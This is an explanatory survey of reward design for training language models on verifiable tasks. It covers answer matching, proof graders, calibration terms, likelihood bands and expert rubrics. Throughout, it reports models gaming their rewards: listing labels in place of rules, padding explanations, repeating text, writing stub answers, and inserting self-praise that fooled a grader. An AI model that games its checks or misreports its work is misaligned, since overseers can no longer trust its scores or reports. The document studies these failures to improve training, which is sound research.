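The standard reward for training models to reason in mathematics and similar subjects depends on whether the model's final answer matches a stored one. Unlike most constraint checks, this scores the main thing the request asks for, but it ignores everything the model writes before the answer.

### How the match works

The program first has to find the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training in which the model puts its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and the program reads only what is there.

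What counts as a match depends on the subject. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) requires identical strings for factual questions but uses a tool called Math-Verify for mathematics, where 1/2 and 0.5 should both count. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) combines a rule-based checker with a small language model, which judges any answer the rules do not accept.

These refinements make the verdict on the answer more reliable, but coverage stays the same. Even a perfect match gives no information about:

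- whether each step follows from the one before
- whether a person could read the working
- whether the model's stated confidence is justified
- whether the method would work on a new case

### Sound and unsound routes to the right answer

Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the step is invalid. Language models also reach correct answers through invalid steps. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) examined 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, and found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of those with a correct answer. Another language model, Claude, judged the reasoning, so the figure depends on Claude's accuracy.

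*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports the same problem in a model based on Qwen3-4B and trained with an answer-only reward. The model made up to 64 attempts at each problem from AIME 2024, a US high-school competition. The share of problems with at least one correct answer kept rising with more attempts. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the share was much lower and seemed to level off near 64 attempts.

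Neither result shows that training on answers makes reasoning worse. In the ideal case of the filtered model, this training improves reasoning, because sound derivations pass the answer check more often than unsound ones. For example, if a model answers 60% of problems correctly and a quarter of those correct answers rest on flawed reasoning, sound derivations make up 45% of all its solutions but 75% of those that pass.

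In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether real training improves the reasoning along with the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 types of problem, scoring only the answers, and measured two properties of the reasoning before and after.

The first is causal importance. The researchers cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of its original answer. They then averaged the difference between $p_k$ and the probability with the full reasoning, $p_T$:

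$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,\,p_T).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is zero when the two probabilities are equal. A score near zero means the model's answer was in effect fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

The second property is sufficiency. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times.

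Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 problem types, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on problem types where accuracy had risen by more than 50 percentage points.

Training on answers seems to maintain the reasoning mainly where it improves accuracy. Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to answer without reasoning. On problem types where both reasoning scores had ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 points more accurate on average than the models that reasoned. On types where at least one score had ended high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. Adding one of the two scores to the reward generally improved both scores and left accuracy about the same.

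*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) found a difference in the same direction with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The model's reasoning scored 0.40 for validity after training on answers alone, and 0.60 when scores for individual steps made up 90% of the reward.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early and well-known example, learned to reason almost entirely from answer checks. Its developers started from a base model and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted scores, one for accuracy and one for format. The model earned the accuracy score when its answer to a mathematics problem matched the reference answer or its program passed the test cases. It earned the format score by putting its reasoning between two tags.

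Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The responses grew steadily longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The reward did not score length or self-correction, so both presumably increased because they helped the model reach correct answers.

The reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The developers suspect this happened because the base model's training data was mostly in those two languages. The reward didn't discourage switching, since a solution in two languages scored the same as a solution in one. The KL penalty was weak, with $\beta$ at 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps. Over 10,400 steps, such a penalty slows the model's drift but doesn't keep it close to the original model.

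For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for language consistency:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}.$$

Reasoning with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones would earn a reward of 0.9 if the target language were English. The developers tested this reward on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. The model's language consistency stayed stable during training with the reward but gradually declined without it. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

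That is a small sacrifice for readable output, although the ratio is another partial verifier, and nonsense written in English would get full marks. The developers also started R1's training with thousands of examples of readable reasoning, and later removed solutions with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks from its training data.

### Proofs, which have no answer to match

A request to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational already states the conclusion, so the reasoning is the whole task. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and tended to approve faulty ones, even those with obvious errors. The researchers therefore trained a language model to grade proofs.

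The researchers collected 17,503 problems from competition archives and had another model write proofs and revise them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The grader was trained to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If its output had the right format, its reward was $1-|s'-s|$, where $s'$ is the predicted score and $s$ the mathematicians' score.

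Like answer matching, this reward ignored the reasoning behind the result it scored, so the grader could invent faults in a bad proof and still earn full credit if its grade was right. To correct this, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians rate the grader's written analyses, trained a second grader on those ratings, and multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's grades stayed as accurate as before. But the second grader both helped set the reward and measured the quality, so part of the gain may reflect its own biases.

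The finished grader supplied the reward for a model that wrote proofs. The writer also had to assess its own work. For a correctly formatted response, its reward was

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m,$$

where $s$ is now the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own score for it, and $m$ is the quality of the self-assessment. If a proof deserves 0, calling it perfect earns nothing, while admitting the faults earns up to 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

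Using a lot of computation per problem, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed these proofs. Shao and colleagues did not train the same model on final answers, so it is hard to tell how much the grader contributed, as opposed to the base model and the extra computation. The method also takes much more work than storing answers, although automatic labels replaced the mathematicians in the last two rounds of training.

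### Lists of cases in place of a rule

An answer can match on every example the program tests without doing what the question asked. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with puzzles about trains. The model reads a description of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and has to find the rule behind the labels, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

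Many different formulas can express the same rule, so the usual check runs the model's formula on the given trains and accepts it if every label is correct. A model can pass by listing the labels (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on), even though such a list can't be used to label a new train.

Helff and colleagues detected such lists by renaming the trains and cars while keeping their colours and other attributes. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions train 0 fails. They gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. These are the results for the models they classed as trained with RLVR:

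| Model | Real rules found, hardest 250 puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest 250 puzzles | Shortcuts, all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0% | 0 | 0 |

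On the hardest puzzles, the usual check would have passed GPT-5 nano, the weakest GPT-5 model, about 77% of the time and GPT-5, the strongest, about 50%. Some shortcuts were also hard to spot by eye. In one case, GPT-5 wrote what looked like a general rule, but its conditions only named particular cars.

Helff and colleagues classed eight other models as not trained with RLVR, and none of these produced shortcuts. They infer that RLVR is responsible. The comparison supports this only weakly, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. Three of the eight rows in the table also show no shortcuts, and GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three quarters of the total.

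Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the usual check and the other by the renamed version. In the first run, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The score on the usual check then kept climbing while the score on the renamed version levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

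Better code was enough to fix the reward here because a program can test whether a rule still holds when the names are changed. There is no comparable test for whether a recipe is good. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one fairly small model, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other kinds of reasoning.

### Explanations that a program can score exactly

An explanation is faithful if it gives the real reasons for a decision, and researchers usually need a judge to check this. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by using decisions made by short programs. Each program is an access policy that allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a computer can work out exactly which features determine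 each decision.

Suppose a policy blocks every attempt to delete files unless the user is an administrator. For a blocked request, the action and the user's role determine the outcome, regardless of the other features. An explanation that cites only those two features gets the full score of 1. If it also cites six irrelevant features, its precision falls to 2/8 while its recall stays at 1, so its combined score (F1) is 0.4. Answer matching gives both explanations full marks as long as they contain the word "blocked".

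Arunkumar and colleagues tested several verifiers on prepared explanations of known quality. They define selection error as the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half. The verifier that read only the decision had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. On a second set of 14 real public policies, its selection error was 0.488.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each verifier. The starting model's explanations scored 0.731 on policies outside the training set. Training on the exact score raised this to an average of 0.871. Training on the decision alone gave 0.714, which is below the starting score by less than the margin of error.

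The decision-only reward provided almost no training signal because the model's responses nearly always contained the right decision. Usually every response in a group passed, so GRPO-style advantages were zero on 137 of the 150 steps. The main drawback was the missed improvement, though in one of the later replication runs a decision-only model ended 0.094 below the model trained on the exact score.

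In the original runs, a verifier that checked the reasons did more damage than the decision-only check. It tested whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. Its selection error was 0.208, much better than chance, yet the two models trained on it learned to cite more and more features, and their true scores fell to 0.667 and 0.639. Unlike the decision-only check, this verifier gave padded explanations an advantage over precise ones. Checking more of an answer can therefore make a reward worse if bad responses score well on the added part.

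The size of the damage varied a lot between set-ups, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why. The task was also unusually easy. A decision-only reward would have changed the model more, for better or worse, if the model had often made the wrong decision.

### Confidence in the answer

A reward based only on correctness gives zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Damani and colleagues measured how this kind of reward affects a model's stated confidence.

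They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also tested it on six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right.

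| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other questions | Calibration error, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With a calibration term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, calibration improved on HotpotQA and got worse on the other questions. If the model always claimed to be certain, that would explain both changes. Its calibration error would then equal its share of wrong answers, which was 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 elsewhere, exactly matching the errors in the table. The error on HotpotQA apparently fell because the model was right more often, not because it had become more cautious.

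The calibration term requires the model to state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 and subtracts the squared distance between $q$ and the outcome:

$$R=v-(q-v)^2,$$

where $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is $p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2$. This is highest at $q=p$, so honesty about confidence pays best. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

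Some other penalties for miscalibration lack the second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has an even chance of being right and honestly states a confidence of 0.5 has an expected reward of $0.5-0.69=-0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns a higher reward of 0.

The calibration term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point. In a second experiment, on mathematics, it cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 at almost the same accuracy. Instructing the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to think about its uncertainty helped much less, lowering its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Even with the calibration term, the error of 0.21 on other questions is large. Damani and colleagues also note that the model could still give high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

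### How much improves along with the answer

Rewarding correct answers should do less harm to the unscored part of a response than rewarding compliance with constraints, such as including a keyword. A model usually needs sound reasoning to get a hard answer right, but it can include a keyword while doing almost nothing else well.

DeepSeek's figures for two intermediate versions of R1 fit this expectation. Between the two versions, the developers trained on problems that rules could score, with the language ratio added. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 59.0% to 74.0%. The score for ordinary requests on AlpacaEval 2 also rose, from 50.1 to 55.8, but the score on ArenaHard, a similar test, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. By contrast, Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu model did much worse on AlpacaEval 2 after training on constraints alone. R1-Zero's responses also grew longer, while those of Goldstein and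 colleagues' model became shorter. But the model in *DeepSeek-R1* is much larger, with 671 billion parameters, so the reward is far from the only difference.

The expectation holds best for properties that help the model reach the answer. Self-correction helped R1-Zero, and it became more common. R1-Zero got no reward for keeping to one language, and Damani's model got none for being honest about its confidence. Neither property developed reliably. In the train puzzles, looking for a general rule was a disadvantage on hard cases, because a list was easier to write and just as sure to pass the check.

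A model can also answer correctly without doing the rest of what the user asked. In *SciIF*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave released models 334 university-level science problems with added requirements, such as stating the units, the assumptions or the range in which a formula applies. Strong models answered more than 80% correctly, but on problems with several requirements, the best model met all of them only 29.6% of the time. The standard was strict, since a model that used the right units without stating them as required would fail. The study compares finished models, so it can't show whether answer-based training caused the omissions.

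None of these studies trained the same model separately on answers and on constraints and then rated both sets of responses the same way. Pyatkin and colleagues' flower-shop prompt would suit such a test because a program could check either the word count or the profit.

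## Experiments that put the unscored part back into the reward

The obvious fix for a constraint reward that ignores the request is to add a term that depends on the request. Guo and colleagues' IntentCheck used a judge that could cancel the whole reward. Other groups have added a reward model's score, a measure of how likely the response is given the request, or criteria about the response's content. These terms mostly stopped answers from getting worse. But where researchers compared the two approaches, models improved less on constraints than they did with the checks alone, and some models learned to exploit the new term.

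### A reward model as a gate

Pyatkin and colleagues kept the constraint checks and added a reward model. Let $V$ be the reward from the checks and $S$ the reward model's score. The final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the average score this reward model gives. With one constraint worth one point, a good answer that passes earns 2, a poor answer that passes earns 0.5, and an answer that fails earns 0 however good it is.

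A poor answer that passes therefore still beats a good one that narrowly fails. In the tiramisu example, the stub was the only one of the four responses without a comma. The gate would cut its reward from 1 to 0.5, but GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the stub's advantage would stay at +1.73. The gate helps only when the group also contains a good answer that passes. If the recipe with a single comma had contained none, the rewards would be 0.5, 0, 2 and 0. The stub's advantage would be about −0.15 and that recipe's about +1.68.

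The table compares the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu model before reinforcement learning, after training on constraints alone, and after training with the gate.

| Benchmark | Before | Constraints alone | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |

With the gate, the loss on ordinary requests shrank from 12.2 points to 1.9, but the gains also shrank, by more than half on IFEval and about three quarters on IFBench. Lighter training may explain part of both differences. The gated run lasted 1,100 steps with eight responses per prompt, while Pyatkin and colleagues typically used 2,000 steps and 16 responses.

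The threshold limits one kind of gaming. A response that scores 7.1 gets the same reward as one that scores 12, so the model gains nothing by pushing scores far above the threshold. It can still learn whatever style lifts a weak answer just over it. Goldstein and colleagues object that a general quality score doesn't separate doing the task from obeying the constraints. The gate also requires keeping a second model in memory throughout training.

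### Rewarding likelihood directly

Yoon and colleagues wanted a term that needed no second model. The reference policy, which most training runs already keep for the KL penalty, can estimate the term that their analysis with Bayes' rule found missing, the probability of the response given the request alone. For a response $y$ to a request $x$, the average log-likelihood per token is

$$\ell(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

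The simplest approach is to reward likelihood directly. Yoon and colleagues tried this on Qwen3-1.7B by adding a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell(y)}$ to the reward of every response that met at least one constraint. The model learned to repeat itself, because repeated phrases are easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the share of its two-token sequences that were distinct fell from 71% before training to about 18%. Response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 from the constraint checks alone.

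The bonus that caused this was small. Judging by the average log-likelihoods, it rose from about 0.02 to 0.05 over training, while the constraint checks gave a reward of up to 1.

### A band of acceptable likelihoods

Their finished method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), pays for likelihood only within a band. Before training starts, the reference policy writes two responses for each training prompt, one to the full prompt and one to the request without its constraints. It then scores both as answers to the bare request. The first response gives the lower bound $\ell_0$ and the second gives the upper bound $\ell_1$. With $V$ again as the reward from the constraint checks, the total reward for a response with log-likelihood $\ell$ is

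$$R=\begin{cases}V & \text{if } \ell<\ell_0\\ V+\alpha\,\mathbf{1}[V>0] & \text{if } \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell>\ell_1,\end{cases}$$

where the bonus $\alpha$ is 0.1. Below the band, a response looks less like an answer to the request than what the model wrote before training, so it earns no bonus. Above the band, it is more predictable than the model's natural answer to the bare request. Yoon and colleagues treat this as a sign of padding and cancel the reward. If the two bounds come out in the wrong order, no response to that prompt can earn the bonus, and the reward is $V$ up to $\ell_1$ and zero above it.

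Here is how the reward would treat four responses to the tiramisu prompt, with invented log-likelihoods and a band from −1.8 to −1.2:

| Response | Log-likelihood | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The single word "Tiramisu" | −4.0 | 1 |
| Full recipe without commas | −1.5 | 1.1 |
| One comma-free sentence repeated fifty times | −0.4 | 0 |
| Full recipe with commas | −1.4 | 0 |

The one-word answer still earns almost as much as the recipe, but GRPO can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in advantage. If a group contains three comma-free recipes and one one-word answer, all four pass, and only the bonus separates their rewards. Rescaling then gives the one-word answer an advantage of −1.73 and each recipe +0.58, whatever the size of $\alpha$. This may be why the exact value of $\alpha$ has little effect on quality. In tests on Qwen3-1.7B with values from 0.001 to 1, quality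 always stayed near its original level, though larger bonuses reduced the gain on constraints.

### What CALIF achieved

Yoon and colleagues trained their five model settings with CALIF on the same prompts they had used for IF-RLVR. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 34.64%, and average quality rose from 4.51 to 4.59. IF-RLVR had raised constraint satisfaction by more than twice as much but lowered quality by 1.55 points.

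On the prompt where the IF-RLVR model had listed four musical terms without defining them, the CALIF model used the required markers and kept the definitions. GPT-5.6 Sol compared the two methods' answers to 1,500 prompts and judged CALIF's better on 1,065 and IF-RLVR's better on 222. The rest were ties, including every pair where the verdict changed with the order of the answers.

CALIF also beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on benchmarks that judge more than mechanical constraints, while IF-RLVR did so in 14. But CALIF preserved useful content without adding much, since its utility score on ComplexBench stayed within a point of the original model's in all five settings and was slightly lower in three.

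The reference policy sets both ends of the band, so CALIF rewards answers that resemble that policy's answers. Yoon and colleagues assume that the model already answers plain requests well. If it doesn't, the reward can't detect an improvement.

They tested the parts of the method on Qwen3-1.7B, their smallest model:

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
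| None (before training) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraint checks alone | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |

Without the lower bound, even a very unlikely response earns the bonus if it passes the checks, so stubs still earn it. The model then behaved much as it did under the checks alone. Removing the upper bound made answers longer and worse, though far less than the direct bonus did.

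Each bound depends on a single sampled response, which could make the band unreliable. To check, the researchers estimated each bound from eight responses and used the margins of error to build a narrower band and a wider one. Both bands gave quality of about 4 and constraint satisfaction of 29% to 31%, so the method doesn't seem to depend on which response is sampled.

### The band compared with a judge

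Yoon and colleagues also tried an LLM judge in place of the band. A response that met at least one constraint earned the same bonus of 0.1 if the judge rated it above that judge's average rating on the training prompts. They tried two judges, the model's starting version and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Starting model | Source of the bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|
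| Tülu 3 8B DPO | CALIF | 29.78% | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Its own judgement | 28.11% | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Larger judge | 26.89% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | CALIF | 43.33% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Its own judgement | 39.33% | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | Larger judge | 41.00% | 5.32 |

On both models, CALIF met the most constraints, and rewards from the larger judge led to the best-rated answers. The quality ratings may overstate the benefit of the judge rewards, because the judges in training had the same instructions as the judge in the final evaluation. Of all 11 measures, including those from the three other benchmarks, CALIF came first on 10 for the Tülu model and 7 for Qwen3-4B.

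The methods differ more clearly in compute than in these scores. A judge has to generate a verdict on each response, and the larger judge has 30 billion parameters. CALIF needs at most one extra pass of the reference policy over each response, plus two sample answers per prompt, prepared in advance.

### The band compared with less optimisation

The easiest protection is to train less, either by stopping early, as Tülu 3's developers did, or by raising the KL penalty. In Yoon and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-1.7B, the KL penalty that fully preserved quality limited the gain in constraint satisfaction to less than one point, while CALIF gained 6.6 points at practically the same quality.

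Both methods use the same reference policy, but the KL penalty compares the model with it on the full prompt, constraints included. The penalty therefore applies to every change in how the model handles constraints, even an improvement. CALIF checks only whether the response is still a plausible answer to the request, and the model can change freely inside the band. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, CALIF still raised constraint satisfaction and largely preserved quality.

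### Putting the content on the list of checks

Goldstein and colleagues changed the prompts as well as the reward. Their training set, LIFT-Train, contains 34,258 tasks that ask for a document on a topic from Wikipedia, usually with a set outline. Most constraints apply to one section, and the scorer reads only that section. In an example about the Ice Hockey World Championships, the history section has to trace the tournament's origins, discuss its significance, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. An LLM judge checks the first two requirements and a program checks the others.

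For a task with an outline, the reward is

$$R=0.1\times(\text{share of outline checks passed})+0.9\times(\text{share of all other checks passed}).$$

The paper calls the larger group of checks "content", but that group also includes keyword counts, language, letter case and emoji counts. Goldstein and colleagues write that a response that met only the formatting constraints would score close to zero, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. If half of the content-group checks are mechanical, a response that passes those and the outline checks but fails every judged check earns $0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$. A real document still earns more, so stubs lose the advantage they have when the reward ignores content.

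While Qwen2.5-7B trained on LIFT-Train, its median response to held-out prompts stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. The median had fallen to 18 words when the same model trained on IFTrain. During the LIFT-Train run, no response shorter than 30 words scored 0.8 or more.

The model's score on the benchmark matching its training task also rose from 0.423 to 0.822. It gained only 1.1 points on IFEval, 0.8 on IFBench, 0.9 on AdvancedIF and 0.3 on ComplexBench, and differences this small could be chance. LIFT-Train seems to have avoided the damage without helping the model much with other kinds of constraints.

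A prompt that asks for several sections may discourage one-word answers whatever the reward. Goldstein and colleagues partly addressed this by training on "flat" prompts, which had no outline and stated each constraint for the whole response, as IFEval does. Answers to these prompts also stayed at a reasonable length, so the outline can't explain the result. But the flat prompts still asked for documents, while IFTrain's requests are more varied. Training on LIFT-Train's prompts with the judged checks removed from the reward would be a cleaner test, but the researchers don't report doing this.

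The judge is the weak point of this reward. It had an F1 score of 0.73 against human labels, and most of its mistakes were lenient, so a model could earn credit for content that a reader would reject.

### Rubrics from experts

LIFT-Train generates its criteria automatically, while other groups have paid experts to write a rubric for each prompt. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user asking for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, a mountain region in the central United States. One of the rubric's seven criteria covers this request. The other six cover the headings, the number of paragraphs, the order of the hikes, whether their durations are given and in what format, and whether two trails from an earlier answer were replaced. The rubric covers much more than a word count does, but no criterion tests whether the durations are correct.

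Experts are too slow to write rubrics for a whole training run, so He and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, automated the process in a method called RIFL:

1. They trained a copy of the model Llama 4 Maverick to write rubrics, using several thousand expert examples.
2. They trained another copy to grade responses, rewarding it for agreeing with experts on each criterion.
3. They trained Llama 4 Maverick itself with reinforcement learning, paying 1 for a response that met every criterion and 0 for any other.

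The share of AdvancedIF prompts on which the model met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. Its score on the conversation test MultiChallenge rose from 37.4 to 40.3. Its IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9 to 90.0.

In early runs, the model learned to add self-praise such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, and the grader accepted these claims. In response, He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be free of odd additions such as long self-evaluations, and its last sentence must be complete. When they removed these criteria, the self-praise and overlong answers came back. Like a rule against copying `<<title>>`, the fix works for a trick that the developers have already seen.

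In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in thinking mode on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria. GPT-5-mini graded the responses, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same set (criteria met) | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF (all criteria met) | 28.2% | 36.6% |
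| MultiChallenge (tasks passed) | 41.1% | 51.2% |

The largest gain was in keeping to earlier instructions over a long conversation, even though every training prompt was a single message. Scores on MultiChallenge, which measures this ability, rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. Mehta and colleagues suggest that doing well on both the training prompts and long conversations depends on keeping track of many requirements at once.

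The experts in Mehta and colleagues' study tried to write criteria for what the user meant. Surge AI, the data company where Mehta and colleagues work, gives the example of a user who asks for the last three characters of each filename to get the file extensions. A literal criterion would reward code that returns "peg" for a .jpeg file, so a better one rewards splitting the name at its final dot. The experts also tested each criterion by editing a response so that the correct verdict changed, then checking whether the judge's verdict changed too. A criterion against alliteration failed because the judge flagged the phrase "his heart" as alliteration, so the experts reworded it.

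The evidence has some weaknesses. The results come from one training run, and Surge AI sells this kind of data. Mehta and colleagues describe AdvancedIF as independently developed, but He and colleagues name Surge as the vendor of its prompts and rubrics. MultiChallenge is therefore the more independent test. Mehta and colleagues checked for reward hacking only by reading a sample of answers from before and after training, and found no systematic decline. Neither group trained the same model on constraint checks alone, so it is unclear how much damage the rubrics prevented.

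### All the criteria or a share of them

The two rubric projects differ on how to combine verdicts. In He and colleagues' tests, rewarding only responses that met every criterion gave an AdvancedIF score of 58.1, while rewarding the share of criteria met gave 53.6. The all-or-nothing reward was better for complex single prompts and system instructions, but the proportional reward was better for instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4 compared with 56.4). A mixture of the two scored 55.7 according to the paper, although the mixture's three category scores average only 52.8.

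The choice of rule affects what a model can neglect. With the hiking rubric, a response that recommends no real hikes but meets the other six criteria would earn 6/7 of the reward under the share rule and nothing under the strict one. But when rubrics are long, the strict rule can leave every response in a group with zero reward because none is perfect, and then GRPO has no training signal. In another of its training projects, Surge AI found that giving credit for each criterion met raised the proportion of tasks that gave any training signal from 16.8% to 82.7%.

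### When the rubric leaves something out

A rubric reward can have the same two faults as a constraint check. The grader may misapply a criterion, which lowers precision, or the rubric may omit something important, which lowers coverage. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with automatically generated rubrics. In some runs a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward, and in others a much stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, did. A panel of three frontier models then regraded the responses against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the training grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected.

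| Questions | Training grader | Share of new credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medical | Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Weak | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | Strong | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the model increasingly learned to earn credit it did not deserve. The grader's typical mistakes were accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion and crediting a claim the response only implied. The strong grader made similar mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

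The strong grader did not solve the other problem. For the medical run that used it, the panel judged the model's answers from before and after training in two ways. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The rubric-free ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

| Aspect | Change after training |
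|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The answers had become almost three times as long, which Mahmoud and colleagues attribute to the rubric's criteria. About 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Only 8.6% went to criteria that verified correctness or required something to be absent. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could go wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

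This is the stub problem in reverse, because a rubric of required facts rewards the model for putting things in, whereas a constraint such as "use no word more than four times" rewards it for leaving things out. In both cases the model neglects whatever earns no reward.

The size of the decline depends partly on how the panel rated answers. Its instructions stressed factual accuracy and favored a short correct answer over a long list with several errors. The explanation also rests on a correlation, since Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with more weight on errors. Rubrics written by experts may be better balanced. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, presence criteria carry 76.1% of the weight, a smaller but still large majority.

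The HealthBench results also show that a higher score on another rubric benchmark is weak reassurance. The medical model trained with the strong grader scored higher on HealthBench, but the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without a rubric. The gains on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge could hide a similar loss. He and colleagues avoided prompts that test factual knowledge, so an AdvancedIF score gives little information about accuracy.

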